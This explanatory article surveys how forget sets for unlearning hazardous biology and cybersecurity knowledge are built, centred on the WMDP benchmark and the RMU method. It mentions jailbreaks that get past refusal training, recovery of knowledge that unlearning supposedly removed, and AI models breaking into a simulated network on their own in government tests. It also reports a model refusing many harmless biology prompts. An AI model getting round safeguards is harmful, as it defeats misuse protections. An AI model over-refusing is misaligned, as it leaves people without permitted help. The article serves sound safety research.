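# Choosing the data for unlearning dangerous knowledge: forget sets built from scientific papers and code, and what they miss

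## What machine unlearning is and what a forget set does

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. In AI safety, this is usually knowledge that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into a computer system. A language model picks up this knowledge during training, and it ends up spread across billions of numerical weights, where nobody can look it up and delete it. Developers therefore give the unlearning method a forget set, which is a collection of texts that represent what the model should lose, and usually a retain set, which represents what it should keep. The forget set stands for a much larger hazard domain, which is all the dangerous knowledge the developer wants to remove.

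### Why remove knowledge instead of training refusal

The standard safeguard against misuse is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. But the model still has the knowledge, and people have kept finding jailbreaks, techniques for getting it to answer anyway. The UK's AI Security Institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. They are getting harder to find, and for biological misuse, the time an expert needed to find one rose forty-fold between two models released six months apart.

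Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, proposed unlearning as a defence against malicious use because a jailbreak cannot bring out knowledge the model no longer has. A developer could also keep dangerous text out of the training data, which is called data filtering. But the training sets of leading models are so large that it is difficult to be sure of catching every harmful document, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Dangerous knowledge can also enter later, when third parties train the model further on data the original developer does not control, according to *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning.

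Unlearning can come after all of that, but researchers have often recovered knowledge that a method had supposedly removed. *ConceptGuard* therefore treats unlearning as "a candidate, not a settled solution". Removal also makes the model less useful for legitimate work, because much of the knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses. Li and colleagues suggested that a company could serve the unlearned model to the public and keep the original for approved users, such as virologists and security professionals.

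### From deleting records to removing a subject

Machine unlearning began as a way to remove specific training data from a system, a narrower problem than removing dangerous knowledge. Cao and Yang (2015) named the process in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They described a user who wants a service to forget a particular record, and a security team that finds an attacker's planted samples in the training data of its malware detector. The system should afterwards behave as though the data had never existed. Deleting the data and retraining achieves this, but took more than a day for one malware detector. Cao and Yang rewrote the learning algorithms so that a model depended only on a small number of sums over the training data. To forget a sample, the system subtracts the sample's contribution from each sum and updates the model, which took less than a second for the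 same detector.

This work gained a practical purpose from Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people demand that companies erase their personal data. Researchers have commonly read the article as also covering models trained on that data, though Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, describe that reading as still under debate. In the simplest privacy cases, the forget set is the list of records in the request, and success has a clear standard, which is a model trained on everything except those records.

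Weapons-related biology has no such list. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual assumption that such knowledge comes from many points in the training data. Some of it may appear in no single document. Bogen and colleagues give the example that a person could derive formulas for toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry curriculum, yet removing all high-school chemistry from a model would probably be too broad. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) regard privacy as the most viable use of unlearning because it involves specific, identifiable data points. They argue that controlling a capability is harder because a model may reconstruct it from harmless knowledge it retained.

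The forget set therefore serves a different purpose in safety work. It is a sample of the target, and the method must also affect text outside that sample. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that the forget set need not come from the model's training data and can even consist of synthetic text built around a concept, provided unlearning generalises from it to other texts with the same characteristics.

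### The general objective

Liu and colleagues write the common form of the problem as follows:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_f)\in D_f}\big[\ell(y_f \mid x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell(y \mid x;\theta)\big]$$

The symbol θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. D_f is the forget set and D_r the retain set. Each forget example pairs an input x with y_f, the response the developer wants after unlearning, which might be "I don't know". Each retain example pairs an input with y, the response the model should keep giving. The loss ℓ gets smaller as the model gives the desired response a higher probability, and 𝔼 means the average over a set. The first average is the forget loss and the second is the retain loss. The coefficient λ, which is zero or more, sets how much the retain loss counts. Unlearning adjusts θ to make the total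 as small as possible.

Some methods don't use a target response. Gradient ascent, one of the simplest, changes the weights so that the model gets worse at predicting the forget set, and badly chosen settings can ruin the model. With or without a target response, the formula contains no definition of danger. It represents the hazard only through D_f and everything worth keeping only through D_r.

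### RMU, the standard example

Li and colleagues published Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) with their benchmark. The method targets the model's internal computation rather than the wording of its answers. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a set of activations, a long list of numbers that encodes what the model has computed about it so far. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations at one fairly early layer when it processes hazardous text.

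It needs two copies of the model, a frozen original and a copy whose weights it updates. The forget loss is

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\big\|M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\cdot u\big\|^2\right]$$

where x_f is a text from the forget set, L_f is its length in tokens, and t runs over those tokens. M_updated(t) is the activation of token t at the chosen layer in the updated copy. The vector u is a random direction of length one, which RMU draws once and then holds fixed, and c is a number that stretches it. The double bars with the square give the squared distance between the two. The loss shrinks as every token of hazardous text, whatever it says, comes to produce the same meaningless activation c·u. Later layers then have trouble processing what reaches them. Li and colleagues concluded from their experiments that the increased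 size of the activations did the work, more than the particular direction.

Left to itself, this would damage the model's handling of all text. The retain loss holds it back:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\big\|M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\big\|^2\right]$$

The retain loss uses the same measure on texts x_r of length L_r from the retain set, but its target is the activation that the frozen original model gives the same token. This loss starts at zero because the two copies are identical, and it grows as the weights drift, so it penalises changes that affect ordinary text. The full loss is L_forget + α·L_retain, where α plays the same role as λ above.

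For Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with about seven billion weights, Li and colleagues set c to 6.5 and α to 1,200 and applied RMU at the seventh layer. RMU changed weights only in that layer and the two before it. They tried runs of 150, 300 and 500 updates, which is very little training for a language model. The forget texts were biomedical papers and passages from public code repositories, and the retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

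The forget loss weights every token in a document equally, so a token in a paper's funding statement would count as much as one in its most sensitive paragraph. The method does not identify which part of a document is the reason for including it in the forget set.

### The 2024 starting point

To measure the effect of unlearning, Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions. Of these, 1,273 cover biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one, at a total cost of more than $200,000. The questions test proxy knowledge, which is close to the hazard but less sensitive, because a public collection of truly dangerous facts would help attackers. A low score suggests that a model lacks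 what a malicious user would need, but a high score is weaker evidence of danger because the model may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

They used MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, to measure what the model keeps after unlearning. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three open models before and after RMU.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
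|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Guessing gives 25%, so Zephyr-7B ended up not far above chance in both hazardous subjects. It lost one point on MMLU. Li and colleagues also tried three older methods on the same model, and the best of them on biology lowered that score only to 43.8% while lowering MMLU to 51.2%. RMU did not train on the test questions, so the drop had to come from the forget texts, although the biology texts included papers that the question writers had used. RMU's losses were much larger than the MMLU average in virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the hazards.

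Newer methods have improved on these scores. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) reports lower biology and cybersecurity accuracy than RMU on Zephyr-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5B, with slightly higher MMLU. However, like many papers, it takes its forget set from WMDP, and a better method does not supply what those texts leave out.

### How a forget set can miss its target

The 2024 chemistry results show how closely the effect of unlearning can follow the forget set. Li and colleagues used no chemistry texts when they applied RMU, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability. Zephyr-7B scored 45.8% on the chemistry questions both before and after unlearning, while Mixtral-8x7B lost half a point and Yi-34B about three. Developers worry about both chemical and biological weapons, but nothing in the forget set connected the two.

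*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026), a study of outdated programming knowledge, points out that very different unlearning methods all require someone to first identify the knowledge to be removed and represent it as data. A forget set that is too narrow leaves the model with dangerous knowledge that its texts don't cover, and one that is too broad also removes knowledge of ordinary science. A forget set may also be full of documents that mention a dangerous subject without teaching anything dangerous about it.

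In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) observe that the facts to keep are a far larger and vaguer set than the facts to forget, since they include everything outside the target. In their view, the retain set in effect defines the forget set.

A made-up example with a mild hazard makes these failures easier to tell apart. Suppose there are ten kinds of lock, and a developer wants a model to lose the ability to explain how to open locks without a key. The developer has 1,000 articles about locks, and 50 of them contain such instructions, covering six of the ten kinds. A selection procedure picks 40 articles for the forget set. Thirty of these contain instructions, covering four kinds of lock, and the other ten are about maintenance.

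Recall is the share of the hazardous documents in a collection that a selection procedure finds, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. If the model trained on the whole collection, the other 20 are missed documents, which are hazardous texts in the training data that nobody labelled as hazardous. Precision is the share of selected documents that are hazardous, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. Coverage is the share of the hazard domain that the forget set represents, here four kinds of lock out of ten, or 40%. Collateral loss is the harmless knowledge or skill that the model loses along with the hazardous knowledge. If the model correctly answered 80% of questions about fitting and repairing locks before unlearning and 65% afterwards, the collateral loss on that test is 15 percentage points.

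A good score on one measure does not guarantee a good score on another. With perfect recall, the developer would find all fifty articles, but coverage would still be 60% because the collection has nothing on the remaining four kinds of lock. Perfect precision would keep the maintenance articles out of the forget set, but unlearning could still damage the model's knowledge of maintenance, because related skills can share the same internal representations. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how unlearning a dual-use subject alters these shared representations and harms related, benign tasks.

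Coverage is the hardest of these to measure in practice. It can be measured in the lock example because the number of kinds of lock is given, but nobody has a comparable list of dangerous knowledge in biology or cybersecurity.

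## Defining the hazard and collecting biomedical papers

A full list of dangerous biological knowledge would make coverage measurable, but it would also help anyone who wanted to cause harm. A forget set raises the same problem, because the most accurate examples of what a model should lose would be texts that spelled out the most dangerous knowledge, and publishing them would give attackers a collection already sorted by experts. AI companies had mostly avoided this by keeping their tests of dangerous capabilities private. Li and colleagues objected that these tests covered only a few specific routes to harm, so a low score did not show that a model was safe more generally, and that outside researchers could not use them to develop defences. They wanted a public benchmark, so they had to describe the hazard without including the dangerous knowledge itself.

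### Three levels of knowledge

Li and colleagues sorted the knowledge in each field into three levels. Basic knowledge, such as the fact that mitochondria are the powerhouse of the cell, is what a model should keep. Hazardous knowledge is what someone could use directly in an attack, and the WMDP benchmark does not explicitly include it. Proxy knowledge, such as expert-level virology, lies between the two, and every WMDP question belongs to this level. Unlearning is meant to remove the proxy knowledge, and the hazardous knowledge along with it, while leaving the basic knowledge intact.

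The levels are meant to measure danger but also measure difficulty. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) tested simple alternatives to unlearning, such as prompts and filters. One filter used a model that had no access to the WMDP texts, yet it still captured the main difference between the questions a model should fail and those it should pass, which is that the questions it should fail are expert-level. The questions it should pass come from MMLU subjects such as college biology. A method could therefore score well by making a model worse at all advanced biology, including the harmless parts.

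### Precursors, neighbours and components

Removing proxy knowledge helps only if the hazardous knowledge depends on it or disappears with it. Li and colleagues looked for precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge.

A precursor comes earlier on the path to the hazard. Their example is published research on how existing pathogens could become more dangerous, which someone might use to develop a new one. They expected that unlearning this research would also remove much of the more dangerous knowledge. A neighbour is similar to the hazard but less sensitive. In chemistry, a single topic can include both harmless and very sensitive questions, so they wrote questions close to the boundary. A component is one of the parts an attack needs. A cyberweapon has several, and a model that has lost its knowledge of one is less help with the whole weapon. Some components also have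 everyday uses, so they chose mainly offensive ones.

The effect of unlearning depends on how the removed knowledge relates to the hazard. Losing a necessary component makes the model less dangerous even if it remembers everything else. The same is true of a precursor, as long as there is no way around it. A neighbour isn't needed to reach the hazard, so removing one helps only if the effect spreads to more dangerous knowledge that the forget set leaves out. Li and colleagues tested for this spread in biology with 122 questions they had withheld from the benchmark as too sensitive.

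### How experts chose the questions

Li and colleagues based the questions on threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would take and where a language model could help. For biology, they used a standard chain that runs from planning an attack, through designing, building and testing a biological agent, to releasing it. The questions fall into six categories, including virology, gene-delivery research and the history of biological weapons. They concentrated on agents that could cause a pandemic, because they thought advances in bioengineering added the most risk there. They mostly left out defensive knowledge such as laboratory safety, since removing it could hinder beneficial uses.

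Some of the gaps in this threat model are deliberate. Li and colleagues say that a public benchmark cannot list every area of dual-use biology, and they limited what they wrote about the final step of the chain because it was too sensitive. As a result, some of the benchmark's gaps are where the knowledge is most dangerous.

They also answered the common objection that knowledge isn't the main obstacle to making a biological weapon because materials and equipment are harder to get. They replied that laboratory automation and outsourcing may weaken those obstacles, that some kinds of knowledge help people get around them, and that knowledge of worse threats raises the expected harm even if the obstacles remain. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes some evidence on this question from a randomised trial, in which help from mid-2025 models gave novices no statistically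 significant overall advantage in virology-related laboratory work. But so few people in either group completed the work that the trial could have missed a real effect, and there were signs of a benefit on some steps. The models in the trial are also well behind current ones.

Besides having two experts check every question, Li and colleagues ran a separate review for sensitive content. Experts flagged questions they considered risky, and the team immediately dropped them. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts then judged every question in those subjects. Outside lawyers also helped assess the benchmark against US export controls, which restrict the transfer of military and other sensitive technical information to foreigners.

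Experts had placed all of the published questions in the middle level, but outside experts later disagreed about some of them. According to a copy of the project's notes on the software index Ecosyste.ms, people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI identified biology questions that had "insufficient dual-use potential". The team removed these in April 2024, along with some cybersecurity questions that were too long. The benchmark had 4,157 questions when Li and colleagues announced it and now has 3,668.

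### Why there was no unlearning for chemistry

WMDP includes chemistry in its definition of the hazard, but Li and colleagues doubted that unlearning it was worth the damage to general ability, so they used the 408 chemistry questions only to measure what a model knows. The damage could be large because 127 of the questions are about general knowledge, which Li and colleagues define as fundamental scientific knowledge of the dangerous materials and their properties. Texts that teach this would overlap heavily with ordinary chemistry courses, a difficulty that Bogen and colleagues raised with their high-school example.

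### The biology forget and retain sets

Li and colleagues built the biology forget set from existing papers that the question writers had used, collected from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which led the project, lists about 24,500 documents in this set on its *WMDP Benchmark* dataset page. That is around nineteen documents for every biology question, so most of the text was probably not the basis for any question.

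These papers were already published, but the selection showed which parts of the literature experts considered relevant to weapons. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio therefore gave the set only to people who registered. Its form asks researchers for their name, institutions and collaborators, and they must agree not to share the set without permission. According to a 2024 copy of the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms, anyone could download the other texts without filling in the form. Later notes link to a page for the biology set on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data.

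The matching retain set is a sample of papers from across general biology. Li and colleagues left out all the papers in the forget set and used keywords to exclude other papers on the topics of the questions. This helps keep hazardous papers out of the retain set, but it can also exclude harmless papers that use the same words, such as a study of how well a vaccine works. A method that trains on both sets therefore has few examples of the harmless research closest to the hazard, where such examples are most needed.

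Li and colleagues did not use this retain set for RMU. They found that RMU worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set, because similar texts could teach the model what it was supposed to lose, so they used Wikipedia articles instead. They acknowledged that this left no precise way to separate what RMU should remove from what it should keep, and they released the biology retain set in the hope that later methods could make better use of it.

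*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports problems with the original forget and retain sets, especially in biology and with methods other than RMU. The texts in the two sets differed in ways unrelated to danger, so a method could get a low loss by using those differences while the model still did well on the hazardous questions. The researchers had a language model turn samples from both sets into questions and answers, which removed most of the irrelevant differences. This could not improve coverage, because the new texts came from the same papers.

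### What follows from using the question writers' papers

The biology forget set depends on what the question writers chose to read. If they didn't know about a hazard, or considered it too sensitive to write about, they had no reason to look for papers on it. Unlearning may still affect some knowledge of such hazards if it generalises well.

The test has the same weakness because its questions come from the same reading. If the test in the earlier lock example covered only the four kinds of lock in the forget set, the model could fail every question after unlearning and still explain how to open the other six. Similarly, a low WMDP score is good evidence that the model lost the knowledge the question writers had in mind, but much weaker evidence that it lost anything they overlooked.

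This way of collecting texts also lowers precision. A question may depend on one fact, but the forget set includes the whole paper it came from, including the background, methods and references. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) prints one of the forget passages, an ordinary introduction to a way of delivering vaccines. When the researchers gave this passage to an unlearned model, the model continued it with meaningless symbols. We can't tell from one passage how common such text is, but Li and colleagues deliberately included gene-delivery research such as this. They recognised its medical benefits but judged that wide public access to the details had little value and could be harmful.

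Still, expert reading seems to be better than the alternative that takes the least work, which is collecting text automatically by keyword. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) used the WMDP biology papers as the standard for other forget sets to match. The keyword set did noticeably worse in biology with one of the unlearning methods.

### Later biology forget sets

Later work has mostly changed the form of the biology forget set and kept WMDP's definition of the hazard. *RepSelect* (2026) doesn't use the papers. Its forget set is 567 short texts, made by paraphrasing three times each of the 189 biology questions, out of 1,273, judged most suitable for unlearning. Its retain set is 1,000 biology documents from the web, which are closer in subject to the forget set than Wikipedia articles are.

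This should improve precision, because each text is about a fact that someone chose to test, with no funding statements or literature reviews. But it also limits coverage to the content of 189 questions. Every test question also has paraphrases in the forget set, so the test can show whether those particular facts are gone but not whether the unlearning extended to anything else.

WMDP has also set the target for data filtering. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, for example, tried to prevent models from learning the biology that the benchmark measures. If the question writers missed something in 2024, all of this later work may have missed it too.

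### New boundaries in 2026

Biosecurity researchers have since proposed other ways to decide which knowledge to restrict. None was designed to produce a forget set, but each also requires deciding at what point knowledge becomes hazardous.

Marshall and colleagues work at the organisation that controlled access to the WMDP biology papers. For their benchmark, 15 specialists wrote 542 prompts and divided them into three sets, each with its own access recommendation.

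| BioTIER set | Prompts | Who should have access |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance: a very narrow group of the most dangerous topics | 249 | Nobody, except researchers who check that the removal worked |
| Biomedical DURC: other dual-use research of concern | 149 | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
| Related Biology: harmless biology, including general information about risky topics | 144 | Everyone |

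Marshall and colleagues recommend removing only the narrowest set from training data. Much of the specialist virology in WMDP's middle level looks more like their second set, which they would reserve for verified scientists. Li and colleagues would instead give approved users the original model, which also contains the most dangerous knowledge. Under Marshall and colleagues' newer proposal, even verified scientists would use a model that had never learned that knowledge.

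BioTIER can also cover material closer to the hazard than WMDP does. A multiple-choice question includes the correct answer, so publishing it reveals some information. A BioTIER prompt is only a request, and Marshall and colleagues share the prompts with organisations that have a record in AI safety research. But the prompts can't serve as a forget set for a method like RMU, which needs texts that contain the knowledge.

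Marshall and colleagues' tests of 52 models show how hard it is to apply a boundary between dangerous and harmless topics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the prompts in the two restricted sets, more than any other model, but it answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Most of the harmless prompts it didn't answer were on topics close to the dangerous ones. Most models also answered every prompt on one dangerous theme, which they don't name. Developers may have left that theme out of their definitions of the hazard.

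*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) covers the genetic sequences and laboratory measurements that specialised biological models learn from, instead of text. It proposes sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from them. The vast majority of biological data would be at level 0, with no restrictions. At level 1, data providers would keep a record of who used the data. Level 2 would require users to prove their identity, level 3 would require approval for each use, and level 4 would add screening in advance. For levels 3 and 4, researchers would send their code to a secure computing system and take away only results that had passed a check.

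The rules would apply only to newly created data. Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent Pathogen Data Board to write definitions that scientists can apply without much personal judgement, and they want deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. This would be stricter than WMDP's standard, which depended on each expert's own view of what was sensitive.

The levels rest on the assumption that a model needs a certain kind of data to gain a closely related ability. Some evidence supports this: two biological models did worse on virus-related tasks when their developers left virus data out of training. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) also found that filtering was effective and selective in protein models, though the effect did not necessarily survive further training. But Bloomfield and colleagues note that some models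 already make useful predictions from basic sequence data, without the more sensitive measurements that the upper levels are meant to protect. If models generalise well enough from unrestricted data, the levels would need revision. Barez and colleagues raised the same problem for unlearning.

Restricting data can also slow legitimate research. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, proposes restricting only a narrow set of pathogen data, which governments would regularly reassess. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia author responded by asking how the data levels would have worked in the first days of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. That would help once officials recognise the outbreak, but scientists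 may need the data before then.

Another option is to restrict the tools. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes levels of access that depend on how risky a tool is and whether the user has a legitimate purpose. The research organisation Biohub already does something like this on its platform, where scientists must apply to work with restricted keywords or sequences and may wait up to 30 days for a decision. Restricting tools avoids the need to decide which texts are dangerous, but it doesn't help with a general language model already trained on the literature.

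These proposals would also leave the 24,500 WMDP papers available. Most of what a language model learns about biology is already published, and new controls on data or tools can't undo that. Developers who want to remove this knowledge from a model still have to choose the texts themselves. Even for biological data, where the proposals are most detailed, Jassi Pannu, one of Bloomfield's co-authors, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that there is "no expert-backed guidance on which data poses meaningful risks", so some developers make their best guess.

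## Collecting security text and code from public repositories

For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues automatically collected passages from GitHub, a website where programmers publish and share code, instead of starting from papers that experts had read. They then used a language model to filter the passages, so the contents of the forget set depended on the search terms and on how the model classified the passages.

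### The search and the ratings

Li and colleagues divided a cyberattack into four stages: gathering information about the target, finding a weakness and building a way to exploit it, breaking in, and keeping control without anyone noticing. They considered the second stage the hardest in most attacks and thought language models could be especially helpful with it. Of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP, 1,242 are about this stage, only 20 are about gathering information, and 271 test background knowledge.

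To build the forget set, Li and colleagues searched GitHub for terms related to the topics of the questions. Mixtral-8x7B, one of the open models they later used to test unlearning, then rated each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed offensive content. A high rating required instructions or code that someone could use in an attack. Licences, lists of resources and passages that only discussed attacks were supposed to get low ratings. The researchers kept only passages rated 9 or 10.

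CAIS lists about 1,000 texts in the released set, or roughly one for every two questions, a far lower ratio than in biology.

The retain set came from GitHub searches on ordinary computing subjects, such as how computers store data and how people build websites. RMU did not use it, for the same reason it did not use the biology retain set, but some later methods do. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) uses both cybersecurity sets to redirect a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. This lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, while its MMLU score fell by less than one point. But none of the retain searches was for defensive security, so this set, like the biology one, probably has too few harmless texts on subjects close to the hazardous ones.

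### What the procedure can get wrong

A keyword search finds only text that contains the chosen words. It can miss an attack tool whose author calls it a testing tool, a guide in another language, or code with almost no explanation. It also can't find material published only in conference talks or on personal websites. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, argues that keyword matching works well for filtering specific facts and events out of data, but that removing more abstract concepts takes a model that can judge the content. Li and colleagues used both methods, but Mixtral rated only what the search had already found, so it could reject irrelevant passages but not recover relevant ones the search had missed.

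The ratings can also be wrong. Code without comments is hard to judge because the model has to work out what the code does, and Mixtral answered only 52% of the WMDP cybersecurity questions correctly. It also rated passages one at a time, so if a project spreads an attack over several files, perhaps no single passage has enough detail to score 9.

Defensive writing causes the opposite problem. A company's report on a break-in may describe the intruder's steps in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. The ratings measured a passage's content regardless of its purpose, so such a report could end up in the forget set. Li and colleagues acknowledge that removing cybersecurity knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers.

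The high threshold improves precision but lowers recall. In the made-up collection of 1,000 articles about locks, 50 contain instructions for opening a lock without a key. Suppose a model rates 20 of these and two harmless articles at 9 or 10. Keeping only those 22 gives a precision of 91% and a recall of 40%. Now suppose it rates another 15 articles with instructions and 13 harmless ones at 7 or 8. Lowering the threshold to 7 would raise recall to 70% and lower precision to 70%.

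Li and colleagues do not report how many passages Mixtral rejected, or whether experts would have agreed with its ratings, so the real procedure's recall is unknown. There is good reason to prefer precision, though, because RMU acts on every token in the forget set, and ordinary code there could damage the model's ability to program.

### How well the texts match the questions

*SHRED* (2026), which presents an unlearning method that needs no retain set, estimates how many WMDP cybersecurity questions have a forget text containing relevant knowledge. Simple keyword matching found a text for 46% of the questions. But when the researchers examined five of the matches, only one text contained knowledge relevant to the question, and the other four just shared some words with it. They concluded that the real figure was roughly 10–15%. Five examples are too few for a reliable estimate, and one-fifth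 of 46% is closer to 9%. Even with keyword matching, more than half the questions had no matching text.

SHRED lowered cybersecurity scores by only about three to five points, far less than RMU. The researchers explain that RMU disrupts the model's reasoning about the whole field, including on questions that the forget texts never covered. Li and colleagues partly wanted this, since they hoped unlearning would extend beyond the examples. But the score alone doesn't show whether a model lost hazardous knowledge or became worse at computing in general.

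Some of the questions are also harmless. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), a paper on another unlearning method, reports a manual check of 128 of the cybersecurity questions and judges that 20 do not test dangerous knowledge. A model that had lost only the dangerous knowledge could still answer those 20, so it should score above the 25% expected from guessing. Gemma 2 9B, the model used in the paper, scored 58% before unlearning. If it did equally well on the harmless questions after unlearning and guessed on the rest, it would score about 30%. If it answered every harmless question correctly and guessed on the rest, it would score about 37%, which is the score the paper's method reached.

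For Zephyr-7B, the calculation behind the 30% figure gives about 28%, almost exactly the model's score after RMU. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports 26.0% for the same model. A difference this small could be due to chance, but a score below 28% may reflect a loss of harmless knowledge instead of better unlearning. The exact target is unknown because retraining the model without the hazardous text is infeasible.

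### Competition write-ups

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, used a much simpler procedure to build their cybersecurity forget set. They wanted safeguards that are hard to undo after a developer releases a model's weights. They took their texts from CTFtime, a website that collects material from capture-the-flag competitions, where teams solve security puzzles. Competitors often publish write-ups of their solutions, and the researchers downloaded these and kept every one longer than 150 characters, or about two lines of text. This gave them slightly over 18,000 texts, about eighteen times as many as in the WMDP set, but no person or model checked whether each one contained anything dangerous.

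*LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* compares the CTFtime set with the WMDP cybersecurity set, among others. Using the CTFtime set with RMU on Mistral-7B lowered the model's scores on three general tests by an average of 37.8%. Most of the damage was on GSM8K, a test of school-level mathematics, where accuracy fell from 50.2% to 4.5%. The WMDP set lowered the general scores by only 1.8%. It also removed slightly more of the target knowledge, leaving the model at 24.4% on the WMDP cybersecurity questions, compared with 27.0% for the CTFtime set.

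Scores on MMLU, one of the three general tests, barely changed with either set, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have concluded that the CTFtime set did no harm.

The table gives results for RMU and for Representation Rerouting (RR), another method that changes a model's activations. Before unlearning, GSM8K accuracy was 50.2% for Mistral-7B and 75.3% for Llama-3-8B.

| Model and method | General scores, CTFtime set | General scores, WMDP set | GSM8K after CTFtime set | GSM8K after WMDP set |
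|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, RMU | −37.8% | −1.8% | 4.5% | 48.2% |
| Mistral-7B, RR | −27.0% | −33.3% | 21.9% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | −33.6% | −12.4% | 1.8% | 51.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, RR | −28.7% | −0.4% | 6.7% | 73.7% |

The WMDP set did less damage in three of the four cases, but with RR on Mistral-7B it almost eliminated the model's ability to solve mathematics problems. Choosing the texts more carefully seems to lower the risk of damage, though the result also depends on the method and the model.

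One possible reason for the loss in mathematics is that competition write-ups work through problems step by step, often with calculations and code. Unlearning may remove that style of reasoning along with the security knowledge. The comparison used Wikipedia articles as the retain set, which contain little such reasoning and so may have done little to protect it. Tamirisa and colleagues had used a different retain set, made up of biology texts and examples of instructions with answers, so these results don't show how well the CTFtime set worked in their own experiments.

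After publishing the first version of their paper, they also discovered that the instruction examples in their retain set contained a significant amount of material that belonged in the forget set. This left a weakness in the safeguard, which they fixed by cleaning the data and retraining the models. The WMDP cybersecurity retain set could have a similar problem, since Li and colleagues describe no step for removing hazardous passages from it.

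### Facts and skill

Even a complete collection of documents about hacking would leave out much of what makes a model good at it. A developer can search for texts that contain facts, such as the commands for a particular tool. But hacking also takes skill at finding mistakes in unfamiliar code, and a model can acquire much of that skill from ordinary programming, which developers want it to learn.

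The WMDP cybersecurity questions test both knowledge of attacks and skill at reading code. About 880 of them, or 44%, are in categories where the model reviews code or interprets network data. A model that reads code well may be able to answer many of these without having seen text about attacks. This may be another reason why so few questions match the forget texts, and why RMU can lower the score on questions the texts don't cover.

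The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the AI Security Institute's view that models increasingly gain the ability to carry out cyberattacks through general improvements in programming and working independently, without specific training for it.

The AI Security Institute's latest results, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), support this view. The test used a simulated company network with strong security controls. Its builders did not deliberately include a way to break in, so a model had to discover one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did this without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 successful runs for GPT-6.2 Astra. These results show that the models could break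 into a network by routes that no document could have described. What a member of the public could do with the models remains unclear, because the institute had switched off their cyber safeguards and nobody was defending the network.

Tests on real products support the same conclusion. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested whether models could find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any at the highest level, which Irregular calls elite.

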